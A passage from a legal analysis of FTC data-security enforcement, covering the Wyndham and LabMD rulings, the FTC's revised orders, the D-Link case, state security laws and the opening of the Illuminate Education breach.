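Wyndham also wanted the court to disregard the FTC's January 2014 order in the separate LabMD case, which stated that careless data security could be unfair. It challenged that order on several grounds, and Judge Ambro counted seven times that it insisted no FTC rule or decision deserved deference. At oral argument, its lawyer said, "I don't think consent decrees count, I don't think the 2007 brochure counts", and agreed that the FTC was asking the court to interpret the statute in the first instance.

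Ambro took Wyndham at its word and reasoned as follows:

1. If no FTC interpretation deserves deference, the court must decide for itself what "unfair" means.
2. A court that does so is interpreting a civil statute in the ordinary way.
3. The "ascertainable certainty" test applies when an agency's interpretation controls, so it does not apply here.
4. Wyndham therefore had a right to notice of what the statute means, but not of what the FTC thinks it means.

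He left the question open in case a later stage of the litigation depended on deference to the agency. The FTC's choice of forum may have helped it. In the cases Wyndham cited for the stricter test, courts were reviewing an agency's decision or considering whether to defer to one. The FTC had sued Wyndham directly in federal court, so there was no agency decision to review. If it had tried the case before its own administrative judge, as it did with LabMD, Wyndham would have had a stronger claim to advance notice of the FTC's interpretation.

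### Notice of the statute

The bar for statutory notice is low because Section 5 is a civil law, its use against Wyndham touched no other constitutional right, and courts expect businesses to look up the laws that govern them. According to Ambro, a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court *could* find its conduct unlawful, even if it cannot foresee that a court would.

Judge Ambro found enough guidance in Section 5(n), which he read as a cost-benefit test. The test weighs the probability and size of the harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid at a given level of security against the costs to consumers of investing in stronger security. Roughly, leaving out a precaution is unfair if the precaution would have prevented more expected harm than it cost. He conceded that some cases would be close, but held that due process does not entitle a company to a standard precise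 enough to eliminate them.

Ambro did no calculation for Wyndham and did not decide whether it had failed the test, only that it should have seen that it might fail. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points, no encryption for certain files and no requirement that some users change default passwords, not merely that these protections were weak. Hackers had also broken in three times. Ambro wrote that after the second attack, the risk of losing in court should have been "painfully clear."

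The repeated break-ins are the most memorable fact in the opinion, but they help show notice for only a small part of the harm. Only the third came after Wyndham had already been broken into twice, and it accounted for about 11% of the affected consumers. Roughly four-fifths were affected by the first attack, when Wyndham had no earlier break-ins of its own to learn from. For that attack, the finding of notice rests on the statute, the crudeness of the alleged lapses and whatever the FTC had published by April 2008.

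### Guidance, complaints and consent orders

Ambro turned to the FTC's publications last, as considerations that reinforced a conclusion he had already reached. He gave them different weights.

The first was *Protecting Personal Information*, the FTC's 2007 guide for businesses. It recommended firewalls, strong passwords, software patches and a plan for responding to breaches. It also told companies to consider encrypting stored data and warned that hackers try default passwords first. The guide did not say that Section 5 required any of this, so Ambro agreed with Wyndham that it could not by itself provide "ascertainable certainty." But the guide could still have helped Wyndham see that its practices might fail a cost-benefit test.

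The FTC's earlier complaints also counted. Wyndham objected that a complaint is an accusation and not a ruling on the merits. Ambro answered that courts consider other informal material, such as agency opinion letters, even under the stricter test. The commissioners must vote to issue a complaint, so each one tells companies with similar practices that the FTC thinks those practices fail. The agency had issued four or five unfairness complaints about data security before the first attack. (The date of the one against the retailer TJX was unclear.)

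Ambro compared the 2006 complaint against the payment processor CardSystems with the one against Wyndham and found that each allegation in the first closely matched one in the second. Both companies had allegedly stored card data insecurely, allowed weak passwords, failed to limit access between computers and done too little to detect intruders.

Ambro also used this comparison to answer Wyndham's objection to the phrase "taken together", which had appeared in the BJ's complaint. Wyndham argued that the phrase made it unclear which failures had broken the law. Ambro replied that a complaint can warn a company without specifying this, and that the allegations against Wyndham matched every item on the CardSystems list anyway. The second reply would not apply to a company that matched only three of the five items.

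In a footnote, he agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were "of little use" for understanding what Section 5 specifically requires, because they contain no admission of liability and mostly govern one company's future conduct. An FTC settlement can therefore contribute to notice, but mainly through the complaint published with it, since the security program in the order adds very little.

In another footnote, Ambro recognized that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read even the complaints. When the judges asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult its complaints and consent orders for guidance, its lawyer could offer no example and said only that a careful general counsel pays attention to the agency. The panel did not have to resolve this, since Wyndham never claimed to have been unaware of these documents. In 2015 the FTC told every business in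 its *Start with Security* guide to learn from past cases, and a company breached after that would find it harder to plead ignorance.

### The settlement

Wyndham settled less than four months after the ruling, so no judge decided whether its security had been unfair. The FTC announced the terms on December 9, 2015, and the district court entered the order two days later.

The order requires Wyndham to maintain a security program for card data and to obtain an annual audit under the card industry's own Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). An independent auditor must certify that Wyndham treats its franchisees' networks as "untrusted", because the first hackers had entered through a hotel. After any further breach of more than 10,000 card numbers, Wyndham must obtain an assessment and give it to the FTC. These duties last twenty years.

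If Wyndham gets the required certifications, the FTC will deem it to comply with the order's security-program provision, unless it has misled the auditor. The BJ's order had left an outside assessor to judge what was reasonable, whereas Wyndham's order names a standard that it can meet to show compliance. The FTC could name one because an industry body had already written detailed requirements for payment card data. The order does not cover Wyndham's information security in general, as the law firm Kelley Drye noted in *Wyndham Agrees to Settle FTC Data Security Case*.

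Wyndham had argued that outsiders can learn nothing about the law from consent orders, but it then announced that its own order set "a standard for what the government considers reasonable" in protecting card data, according to The D&O Diary's *Wyndham Worldwide Settles Data Breach-Related FTC Enforcement Action* (2015). Its lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Wyndham and FTC Agree to Consent Order Ending Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015), recommended the order to other companies that handle payment cards as guidance on what the FTC expects. They were probably right that the order is useful in practice, but its assurance about certification applies only to Wyndham. Another hotel chain that passed the same audit could not invoke it in court.

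### What the ruling leaves open

The Third Circuit was reviewing a motion to dismiss, so it had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true. At trial, Wyndham might have shown that it had more protection than the FTC alleged, or that the missing measures would have cost more than they were worth. A company would have a stronger notice argument than Wyndham did if it had even an outdated firewall, encrypted most of its files, or was attacked only once, by an unfamiliar method.

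Wyndham also made little use of several arguments. It did not seriously claim that the statute itself was too vague, although Ambro strongly suspected that this claim would have failed. Its only argument that its practices could pass a cost-benefit test was one sentence in a reply brief, which he dismissed as "[t]oo little and too late." It barely raised the other half of the due-process rule, which forbids laws so standardless that they invite discriminatory enforcement. A better-prepared defendant could raise all of these arguments without asking the court to overrule anything.

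Courts sometimes demand clearer notice when a civil statute carries penalties close to criminal ones. Ambro noted that he did not know what remedy the district court might impose, and Wyndham had not said what remedy it faced. Unlike Section 5, some state statutes penalize first violations. A company sued under one could argue that it deserves more warning than Wyndham got, though an ordinary fine may not be severe enough for a court to apply a stricter notice test.

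### Critics and defenders

An analysis on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, called the ruling a "split decision" because the court had refused to treat the FTC's settlements with other companies as the standard for judging Wyndham. Hurwitz, the critic of the "common law" comparison, went further, concluding that the FTC had lost its campaign to create a general law of data security. He wrote that the agency would have to win cases on the merits or issue binding rules to shape industry norms.

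Abbott (2015), in *Wyndham Decision Highlights FTC Role in Cybersecurity*, thought Hurwitz understated the agency's position. He read the opinion to mean that the FTC's guidance and consent decrees already gave companies enough notice, and expected the agency to keep winning if it could prove its facts and show that stronger security was worth the cost. He was right about the FTC's prospects, but he does not address the footnote in which the court found the consent orders of little use. Hurwitz seems to ask for more than the FTC needs. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the agency can win without having created a general law, because the duty comes from the statute.

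The two largely agreed on policy. Abbott had complained in 2014 that the FTC expected businesses to work out their duties from many one-off settlements. He also warned that large firms might welcome expensive requirements that their smaller rivals could not afford. He wanted guidelines that would limit when the FTC could act but not prescribe how companies should secure their data.

Stegmaier, who with Bartnick had criticized the FTC's notice in 2013, made the constitutional argument to a House committee. He acknowledged that the agency had worked to improve its guidance, but maintained that a company acting in good faith must be able to identify the agency's standards with "ascertainable certainty." The Third Circuit later declined to apply that test to Wyndham, without saying that the FTC would have met it.

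The most detailed criticism is *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, a *Columbia Law Review* comment published after the LabMD ruling. It mainly objects that the FTC judges security in hindsight. The FTC usually starts with a breach, identifies measures that would have stopped it, and asks whether leaving them out was reasonable. But a company planning its security must divide its budget among many possible attacks without knowing which will occur. The comment draws on the scholars Geoffrey Manne and Kristian Stout, who argue that the FTC in effect holds any company that suffers a breach strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault.

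That last charge goes too far, because the FTC has closed some breach investigations without acting. But those files are rarely public, so outsiders cannot check how often a company with decent security avoids enforcement.

The comment is more convincing about vague complaints. Ambro had faulted Wyndham for not identifying any vague allegation, and the comment supplies some from a 2013 complaint against the phone maker HTC. The FTC accused HTC of lacking "adequate privacy and security guidance" for its engineers. A rival could read that and still not know what guidance would be adequate. FTC orders also require outside assessments, which might have shown what satisfies the agency, but the comment points out that they are available only through a freedom-of-information request and reveal little.

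Defenders of the FTC replied that many areas of law rely on flexible reasonableness standards. In a Third Circuit brief, the digital-rights groups CDT and EFF (2014) warned that Wyndham's due-process argument would endanger a broad range of such law. Negligence law, for example, requires drivers and doctors to take reasonable care, though no agency has listed every precaution in advance. The comparison helps the FTC less than it seems to, because courts have explained negligence in a great many cases.

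Semendyai took a middle position in *Due Process and the FTC's Fair and Reasonable Approach to Data Protection* (2016), arguing that the FTC's complaints can give fair notice but that its consent orders cannot, because they are contracts. Ambro reached a similar conclusion.

### The effect of Loper Bright

Ambro's levels of notice depend on when courts defer to agencies, and the Supreme Court has since changed that. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a federal statute silent or ambiguous had to accept any permissible interpretation by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs judicial review of federal agencies, requires courts to decide questions of law for themselves. Courts must now find a statute's best reading, and they may consider the agency's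 view but don't have to accept it.

The Wyndham ruling easily survives the end of *Chevron* deference, because the Third Circuit interpreted the statute without deferring to the FTC. Commentators disagree about how much the agency lost. ProMarket, an online publication, reported that the FTC had rarely relied on *Chevron*. The article *Stay Inside the Lines* gives the change more weight, stressing that the FTC must now persuade courts that its interpretation is the best one, not merely a reasonable one.

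*Loper Bright* seems to weaken companies' fair-notice defense. Ambro's stricter test protected them from agency interpretations that courts had to accept even when a better reading existed. If courts no longer have to accept such interpretations of statutes, the main reason for the stricter test disappears, and most companies, like Wyndham, are entitled only to notice of the statute. Judges would owe the FTC no deference on what "unfair" means, but companies would lose much of the argument that the FTC should have explained its view first. The stricter test could still apply to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations, which *Loper Bright* did not address.

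The Supreme Court recognized an important exception for cases where Congress deliberately gives an agency discretion, including through flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) and Keane (2026) both say the delegation need not be explicit. The day after the decision, *How much deference must courts give federal consumer protection agency determinations*, a post on a consumer-law blog run by the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that "unfair" is such a word, partly because Congress refused in 1914 to list unfair practices. On this view, a court should uphold the FTC's decision if the three conditions in Section 5(n) are met and the agency's reasoning is sound.

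The argument is plausible for a decision that the Commission reaches after a hearing. It is weaker when the FTC sues in federal court, as it did with Wyndham, because the agency has then decided only to bring a case. The argument would also give the FTC more freedom to define the duty but require it to define the duty more clearly before enforcing it. If the agency may choose among several reasonable meanings of "unfair", companies cannot predict its choice by reading the statute, and Ambro's reasons for requiring "ascertainable certainty" apply again.

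*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, so it does not bind state courts applying state law. A company would first need to know how much a state's courts defer to the attorney general's interpretation before it could raise this kind of notice defense against that attorney general, over either data security or AI safeguards.

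## LabMD and the limits on vague orders

LabMD, a small medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer, refused to settle, unlike Wyndham and almost every other company the FTC had accused. It fought the case for nearly five years, and in June 2018 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against it. The court held that the order, whose core terms matched those of the BJ's settlement, was too vague for a judge to enforce. It did not find that LabMD's security had been adequate.

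### The file and the firm that found it

LabMD held personal information on more than 750,000 patients. In 2005 its billing manager installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on her work computer, against company policy. LimeWire users chose a folder to share, which anyone else on the network could search and copy from, and she chose "My Documents". Between July 2007 and May 2008 that folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people. Two to five million people were logged in to the network at any given time.

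Tiversa, a data-security firm, searched such networks for sensitive files and then tried to sell its services to the companies that had exposed them. It downloaded LabMD's file in February 2008 and approached the company that May. The agency's trial judge, whom Tjoflat quotes in the 2018 opinion, found that Tiversa falsely told LabMD that others were searching for and downloading the file. The judge called this Tiversa's "usual sales pitch". LabMD removed LimeWire and refused to buy anything.

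Tiversa then gave the file to the FTC, which had been asking it for information about companies' security. Tiversa was in talks to be acquired and did not want to receive a formal demand in its own name, so it created an entity called the Privacy Institute to receive one. Tiversa's chief executive told an employee to put LabMD at the top of a list of breached companies for the FTC, according to a 2016 ruling by a different panel of the Eleventh Circuit. The list included none of Tiversa's current or former clients. Tiversa hoped the listed companies would hire it because they feared the FTC.

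The FTC opened its investigation in 2010 and issued a complaint in 2013. It relied partly on Tiversa's false claim that at least four other internet addresses had downloaded the file, over the dissent of at least one commissioner. Apart from the FTC, the only outsiders known to have received the file were Tiversa and a Dartmouth College professor who got a copy from Tiversa for research. LabMD stopped operating in January 2014 and blamed the cost of the FTC's investigation and lawsuit.

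### How likely the harm must be

Under Section 5(n), a practice can be unfair only if it causes or is "likely to cause" substantial injury. D. Michael Chappell, the FTC's chief administrative law judge, dismissed the complaint in November 2015 because he found neither. According to the FTC's summary of the decision, he wrote that the agency's lawyers had at best proved the "possibility" of harm, not any "probability". He gave no weight to Tiversa's evidence, which a former Tiversa employee had contradicted.

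Chappell also rejected the broader theory that every patient in LabMD's records was likely to suffer injury because the company's network was "at risk" of a future breach. Under that theory, the FTC would hardly have needed the LimeWire file. Wagner, in *When Do Data Security Breaches Cause Substantial Consumer Harm?*, called the facts "convoluted and unique" but thought other companies could still learn from the dismissal.

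In July 2016 the three sitting commissioners unanimously reversed him. According to the FTC's announcement, they found that LabMD had no system for detecting intruders, did not monitor traffic across its firewalls, gave employees essentially no security training, and never deleted any patient data. They found substantial injury on two separate grounds. Disclosing sensitive medical information was enough in itself, even if nobody lost money, and leaving the file open to millions of people for eleven months was likely to cause further harm, such as medical identity theft.

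On the second ground, the commissioners read "likely" to mean a significant risk, so a practice could be unfair even at a low probability of injury if the possible injury was large. They relied on International Harvester, a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel. WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision, Articulates Standard for Substantial Injury* reports that they called it "the quintessential unfairness case".

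Suppose one lapse has a 2% chance of costing 9,300 people $1,000 each, and another has a 60% chance of costing consumers $100,000 in total. The expected loss is $186,000 from the first lapse and $60,000 from the second. If "likely" means "probable", as Chappell held, only the second lapse can be unfair, so the FTC cannot weigh the larger expected loss against the cost of preventing it. On the commissioners' reading, the FTC can weigh both.

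The commissioners also held that the FTC should judge the likelihood of harm as of the time of the practice, regardless of what happened later. This seems right, because a company that leaves a medical file open for eleven months takes the same risk whether or not a thief finds it.

The comparison with International Harvester is less convincing. The accident rate there was tiny, but it had been measured across many machines, and the accidents could kill or disfigure people. For LabMD's file, the FTC had expert predictions about what criminals might do with such information. The commissioners may not have needed the comparison, since their announcement said the FTC's lawyers had proved that both the likelihood and the magnitude of the harm were high.

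LabMD then asked the Eleventh Circuit to suspend the order while it appealed. In November 2016 Judges Martin, Jordan and Jill Pryor agreed and doubted both of the commissioners' grounds. They pointed out that under the FTC's own 1980 policy statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. They also consulted the dictionaries the commissioners had cited and concluded that "likely" does not cover something with a low likelihood.

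The judges did not settle either issue, because they were deciding only whether LabMD had raised a serious legal question. But they had these doubts when *Chevron* still required them to defer to any reasonable reading by the FTC, so the low-probability reading is harder to defend now than it was in 2016.

### The FTC's case for a flexible order

The commissioners' order required LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program, hire outside assessors, and notify the people named in the file. By then LabMD had no employees and less than $5,000 in cash. It kept its remaining records on an unplugged computer in a locked room. It estimated the assessment could cost more than $250,000 and postage for the notices would cost $4,371.

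The commissioners had already refused to suspend the order in the FTC's *Order Denying Respondent LabMD, Inc.'s Application for Stay of Final Order*. They said LabMD's estimates ignored the order's flexibility, since a company with one offline computer would need a much smaller program than a working laboratory. LabMD also argued that the order was unconstitutionally vague. The commissioners replied that the order's "touchstone" was reasonableness, which they called a practical standard that worked in LabMD's favor.

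They added that many consent orders had contained identical core provisions for more than a decade, citing BJ's as an example. This was weak evidence that the terms were enforceable, because the companies had agreed to them and no appeals court had reviewed them. The overlap also meant that if the Eleventh Circuit found LabMD's order too vague, the same objection would apply to the FTC's standard security order.

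### What the court assumed

LabMD gave the Eleventh Circuit several reasons to set the FTC's order aside. Judge Tjoflat, writing for a new three-judge panel, considered only whether the order was enforceable.

He began with the FTC's complaint. If the FTC had alleged only that an employee installed LimeWire and exposed the file, he wrote, it could have obtained a narrow order that was easy to enforce. The FTC instead used the LimeWire incident to challenge LabMD's whole security operation. It listed general measures the company had failed to take and alleged that these failures, "taken together", were unreasonable, so an order matching the complaint had to cover the entire program.

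Tjoflat read Section 5 to require that a charge of unfairness rest on a well-established legal policy as well as consumer injury. The commissioners had not named a policy, so he supplied the common law of negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had negligently invaded its patients' right of privacy and that this was unfair.

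The policy requirement was therefore no obstacle for the FTC in this case, and it would be easy to meet in most data-security cases, where the charge is nearly always carelessness. But relying on negligence revives the dispute about harm. The definition of negligence that Tjoflat quotes requires an actual invasion of another person's protected interest, whereas Section 5(n) also covers likely injury. If a company left a database open and nobody found it, the FTC might struggle to show that the practice violated the law of negligence.

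### Why an order must be specific

After assuming unfairness, the court considered what would happen if LabMD disobeyed the order. The FTC can enforce an order in two ways. If the FTC issued the order after its own proceedings, it can ask a federal court for civil penalties, which in 2018 ran up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. A year of noncompliance could have cost LabMD about $15 million. If a federal judge issued the order as an injunction, the FTC can ask the judge to hold the company in contempt, but must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company did what the injunction forbade.

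Tjoflat found that both routes require a specific order. The Supreme Court had told the FTC in 1965 that its orders must be "clear and precise", because the penalties for breaking them can be severe. The federal rules of procedure require an injunction to describe "in reasonable detail" the acts it forbids or requires. Punishing a company under an order too vague to understand would deny it due process.

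Wyndham argued that it could not be held liable because it lacked fair notice. In LabMD, Judge Tjoflat assumed that the company was liable and asked whether the FTC had told it clearly enough what to do next.

He tested the order by imagining a contempt hearing:

1. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's program lacks a measure, "x", and so is not "reasonably designed".
2. LabMD calls an expert, who testifies that a reasonable program does not need x. The FTC calls an equally qualified expert, who testifies that it does.
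3. The judge looks to the order to decide between them, but it does not mention x or give any standard for choosing. The FTC therefore cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence.
4. Suppose the judge orders LabMD to adopt x anyway. The judge has now changed the order at a hearing that was supposed to determine only whether LabMD had broken it.
5. The FTC decides that x was not enough and comes back to ask for "y", and later for "z".

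Tjoflat wrote that by the end, the FTC would in effect be LabMD's chief executive and the judge its operating officer, an arrangement he said Congress could not have envisioned. He concluded that the order was unenforceable, and the court vacated it.

Tjoflat had assumed that negligence was the right standard for LabMD's conduct, and judges and juries in negligence trials routinely choose between opposing experts. He treated a contempt hearing differently because the court would be punishing disobedience, which calls for stronger proof, and would also be deciding how the company must run its security from then on.

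These reasons are persuasive when competent experts disagree, but the hypothetical leaves out the easy cases. A company might sign an order to maintain a reasonable program and then build no program, or leave every password at its default setting. It would have trouble finding a credible expert to defend that. Under Tjoflat's reasoning, the order would apparently be unenforceable even then, because he judged the wording of LabMD's order in the abstract, before LabMD had been accused of violating it.

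A state attorney general could face the same objection. If the attorney general won an order requiring "adequate" safeguards, the developer could argue at a contempt hearing that the order was too vague to enforce, although state courts have their own rules about injunctions.

### The order beside narrower ones

The opinion contains one example of an order that Tjoflat would probably have upheld. The table compares that example with the order against LabMD and with a term from the FTC's later order against the video-call company Zoom, which the Atlantic Council researchers cite.

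| | What the company must do | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| LabMD order | Maintain a program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards "appropriate" to the company and its data | Whether a sound program needs the measure that the company left out |
| Tjoflat's alternative | Eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorized programs | Whether an employee could still install one |
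| Zoom order | Limit the rate of log-in attempts | Whether the company limits them |

Tjoflat complained that the FTC's order against LabMD contained no prohibitions, but his own alternative also requires the company to act. The FTC can therefore still order companies to take positive steps, as long as a judge can tell whether they have taken them. His alternative is also stricter than the FTC's order in one respect, because a company told to "eliminate the possibility" cannot argue that a precaution cost too much, as it could under a reasonableness standard.

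A narrow order about LimeWire would have addressed the billing manager's mistake, but not the conditions that let it go unnoticed for years. LabMD could have blocked every unauthorized program and still kept patient records indefinitely and trained no employees. In a later post for businesses, the FTC wrote that it has always aimed its orders at the system that let a mistake happen, and that blaming an individual's error should not end the inquiry. Most security engineers would probably agree.

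### What the court left undecided

The Eleventh Circuit's ruling is narrower than commonly thought. The court did not decide whether LabMD's security was unfair, whether exposing medical information is a substantial injury in itself, or whether a small chance of serious harm counts as "likely". It also did not rule on LabMD's arguments that the FTC had no authority over its data security and had given no fair notice of what it required.

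The LabMD court's statement that an unfair practice must offend a well-established policy may not bind later courts. Judge Tjoflat wrote it in firm terms, but the court assumed that the FTC had met the requirement, so the outcome did not depend on it.

The Eleventh Circuit did not discuss settlements. LabMD's order followed a trial, while BJ's and dozens of other companies had agreed to their orders. Even so, if the FTC sought penalties under a consent order, the judge would face the same wording and the same disagreement between two experts. The ruling binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the FTC Act lets a company challenge a Commission order in any circuit where it does business. A national company could therefore usually choose the Eleventh Circuit, which gave the FTC good reason to rewrite its orders everywhere.

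### The FTC's new orders

Andrew Smith, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described the changes in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020). He wrote that the agency had been "mindful" of the LabMD decision. The agency had held a hearing in December 2018 on how to improve its orders. In 2019 it announced seven revised orders, including ones against the credit bureau Equifax and i-Dressup, a games site for children.

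The first change was to add specific safeguards aimed at the failures in each complaint. Smith's examples were yearly employee training, access controls, monitoring for security incidents, systems for installing software patches, and encryption. He said the change would make the FTC's expectations clearer to companies and the orders easier to enforce.

The second change made outside assessors more accountable. Under the BJ's order, an assessor could certify a program with little supervision. Assessors must now identify the evidence for their conclusions, including the documents they reviewed, the employees they interviewed and the samples they took independently. They must keep their working papers and cannot use certain legal privileges to withhold them from the FTC. The agency also approves each assessor and reconsiders that approval every two years.

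This second change may matter more than the first for the problem Tjoflat identified. If the FTC thinks a company needs "x", it no longer has to begin with a contempt hearing. It can read the assessor's papers, ask why the assessor accepted a program without x, and refuse to approve that assessor again, all without a judge deciding what "reasonable" means. The FTC thus gained more influence over the general standard after a court had held it unenforceable.

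The third change involved senior management. Each year the company must present its written security program to its board, and a senior officer must certify to the FTC that the company is complying. Smith compared this to securities law, which also uses sworn certifications. He cited a 2013 study in which companies with a security executive in top management had a 35% lower probability of breaches. The study gives some support for involving executives, but it did not test annual certifications, and companies that promote their security chiefs probably take security more seriously in other ways.

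In some cases the FTC went further and bound executives personally. The 2020 order against InfoTrax, which ran computer systems for multilevel marketing companies, named an executive as well as the company. It also required InfoTrax to hire testers to try to break into its systems and to detect unknown files uploaded to them. A judge could check either requirement without competing expert testimony on what "reasonable" means. Under the later order against Drizly, its chief executive must, for ten years, set up a security program at any other business he leads that collects information on more than 25,000 people.

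*FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (Meal, Visser and colleagues, 2020) argues that the FTC had not solved the problem. The best evidence for this view is in the new orders themselves, which Atlantic Council researchers found still require a company to assess reasonably foreseeable risks and design safeguards that control them. Tjoflat's x, y and z would cause the same trouble under that clause as under LabMD's order. But a court could now strike out or refuse to enforce the general clause and leave a list of definite duties in place.

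### D-Link

The FTC's case against D-Link, which sells internet routers and cameras, raised the same two issues as LabMD, first the likelihood of harm and then the content of the order. The FTC sued in federal court in 2017, alleging that D-Link had advertised "advanced network security" while its camera software contained a fixed username and password, both "guest", and its mobile app stored login details in readable text. The FTC brought five counts of deception and one of unfairness.

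In September 2017 Judge James Donato dismissed the unfairness count against D-Link but let the FTC rewrite it. WSGR Data Advisor (2017), a law firm's newsletter, reports that he found the FTC had described "a mere possibility of injury at best". The agency had not identified one consumer whose information anyone had taken or misused, and had offered no facts showing that this was likely. Donato rejected D-Link's fair-notice argument that the FTC must announce security standards before suing.

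Donato also suggested a way for the FTC to show injury without predicting what hackers might do. A customer who pays for a secure router and gets an insecure one has lost money on the day of purchase, and he thought this would probably be close to a substantial injury. But the theory works best when the seller advertised security, which makes an unfairness case more like a deception case. It would have done little for LabMD's patients, who had not chosen the laboratory for its data security.

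Three of the deception counts survived, and for those the FTC had to show only that D-Link's claims about its security were false and mattered to buyers. WSGR Data Advisor concluded that the FTC's unfairness claims would do better before the agency's own judges than in federal court. That was a fair inference in 2017, after the commissioners had reversed Chappell. But seven months after the newsletter appeared, the Eleventh Circuit vacated the commissioners' order against LabMD on appeal because it was too vague to enforce.

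In November 2018 Judge Donato refused to decide the D-Link case without a trial because too many facts were in dispute, according to JD Supra's *FTC Settles Data Security Case*. The parties settled the case in July 2019. By then the FTC was describing it as a misrepresentation case.

D-Link agreed to maintain a software security program for twenty years. The order specifies much of what the program must include:

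- planning for security and listing in advance how attackers might get in, which engineers call threat modeling;
- testing products for vulnerabilities before release, and monitoring them for flaws afterwards;
- updating the devices' built-in software automatically;
- accepting reports of flaws from outside researchers.

An assessor approved by the FTC must review D-Link's security program every two years for ten years, and cannot rely only on what managers say. The FTC explained in a post for other businesses that a senior manager must also certify compliance every year. Since a federal judge would have to sign this order, a breach could lead to the kind of contempt hearing that Tjoflat had imagined. A judge could tell whether D-Link had tested a router before selling it, although the two sides might still argue about whether it had tested enough.

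D-Link can also satisfy the security-program requirement by having the assessor certify it under a product-development standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Wyndham had a similar option under the payment card industry's standard. Where such a standard exists, offering this option is probably the neatest solution to the vagueness problem.

The Cause of Action Institute, a legal group that represented D-Link, emphasized that the company paid nothing and that the settlement contained no finding of liability. Both points are accurate, but many FTC security settlements share these features. The 2017 ruling on harm was a more distinctive win for D-Link.

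### More detailed orders under the same standard

The LabMD ruling changed what the FTC writes in its orders much more than what it considers unlawful. After 2018 the agency kept accusing companies of failing to provide "reasonable" security and kept bringing cases about exposed data. Atlantic Council researchers examined the fourteen orders in their collection that came after the ruling. Twelve require regular penetration testing, eight require access controls, seven require the company to log and monitor access to sensitive information, and six require multifactor authentication. Nine set a deadline of between 30 and 180 days for putting the security program in place.

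The Eleventh Circuit's ruling was probably not the only cause of the 2019 changes. The FTC had begun adding detail to its orders several years earlier, when it moved from companies that stored data to companies that made devices and apps. Its 2013 order against the phone maker HTC covered secure programming and how to handle outside reports of flaws. Its order against Uber mentioned managing access keys and paying researchers who find bugs. Smith also presented the 2019 changes as a priority that he and the FTC's chairman had brought to the agency. The ruling did, however, make this detail close to a legal necessity.

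The FTC's orders went beyond fixing what had gone wrong in each case, although Tjoflat seemed to want them limited to that. The FTC ordered six companies to adopt multifactor authentication, but only three complaints in the whole collection faulted a company for lacking it, so at least three of the six had not been accused of that failure. A company that litigated could object to this, but companies that settle have little reason to, especially over a precaution they would probably take anyway.

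Data retention requirements developed in the opposite way. The FTC had faulted both BJ's and LabMD for keeping data too long, but neither order specifically required deletion. In 2023 it began ordering companies to publish a schedule stating why they collect each kind of information, why they need to keep it, and when they will delete it. The researchers suggest that companies may not have been doing this under the general, risk-based programs. If so, the old orders had a practical weakness as well as the legal one.

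Companies outside these cases can learn more from the new orders than from the old ones, because the new orders list specific measures, such as penetration testing, where the old ones used the word "appropriate." But the new orders don't bind those companies any more than the old ones did. A company that never signed one can still ignore the list and argue in court that its own security was reasonable.

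The added detail also makes the orders go out of date faster. A specific twenty-year order from 2010 might well have required the periodic password changes that the FTC later abandoned, and kept that duty in force until 2030 unless someone asked to change it. The general clause on risks protects against this, which helps explain why the FTC kept it. A shorter term also helps. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that two more recent proposed orders, including one against Illuminate Education, would expire after ten years.

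## Illuminate Education, pursued by the FTC and three states

While the FTC was settling its data-security cases, states were writing their own laws on "reasonable" security, and their attorneys general were enforcing them. State and federal enforcers both pursued Illuminate Education, which sells software that schools use to track grades, attendance and behavior. Around New Year 2022, an intruder stole data on millions of students from the company. California, Connecticut and New York announced settlements with it in November 2025, and the FTC followed a few weeks later. Because the settlements rest on the same facts, the differences between them come mostly from the enforcers and their laws.

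### How states defined reasonable security

Massachusetts came closest to writing specific rules. Its data-security regulation, in force since March 2010, requires any business that holds certain personal information about a resident to keep a written security program. It also requires specific measures, such as encrypting personal information on laptops, keeping firewalls and software patches reasonably up to date, and preventing terminated employees from accessing records. Companies must take the technical measures only where feasible, and may fit the program to their size and resources.

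California's legislature required "reasonable security procedures and practices" without defining them. In February 2016 the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, published a report on 657 data breaches from the previous four years. In it, she adopted a list of twenty controls from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit organization, as the minimum for anyone holding personal information. Failing to implement all the controls that applied to an organization, she wrote, "constitutes a lack of reasonable security." The report was guidance and did not bind courts, but companies could learn from it, before a breach, what the attorney general would probably argue afterwards. Learning this from the FTC's settlements took much more work.

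New York's SHIELD Act, passed in 2019, falls between the two. It requires reasonable safeguards, such as putting someone in charge of the security program, identifying foreseeable risks, training employees, choosing capable contractors, testing the controls, and disposing of data that is no longer needed. A company whose program has these elements can make a strong case that it complied. Most of the examples resemble requirements in the FTC's Safeguards Rule.

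*The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016), by the law professor Danielle Citron, draws on interviews and on records obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Citron found that attorneys general had often acted on privacy before federal agencies did, helped by local knowledge, specialized staff, broad statutes and cooperation between states. She also thought they relied too much on informal agreements that carry little legal weight, and too seldom published letters explaining why they had closed an investigation. Critics had made much the same complaints about the FTC.

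### The break-in

In late December 2021, someone tried five sets of stolen access keys on the Amazon cloud account where Illuminate kept student data. The fifth set worked. It belonged to a former employee with administrator privileges, and nobody had disabled it after the employee left, which was in April 2018 according to the FTC's *Complaint*, or in 2017 according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

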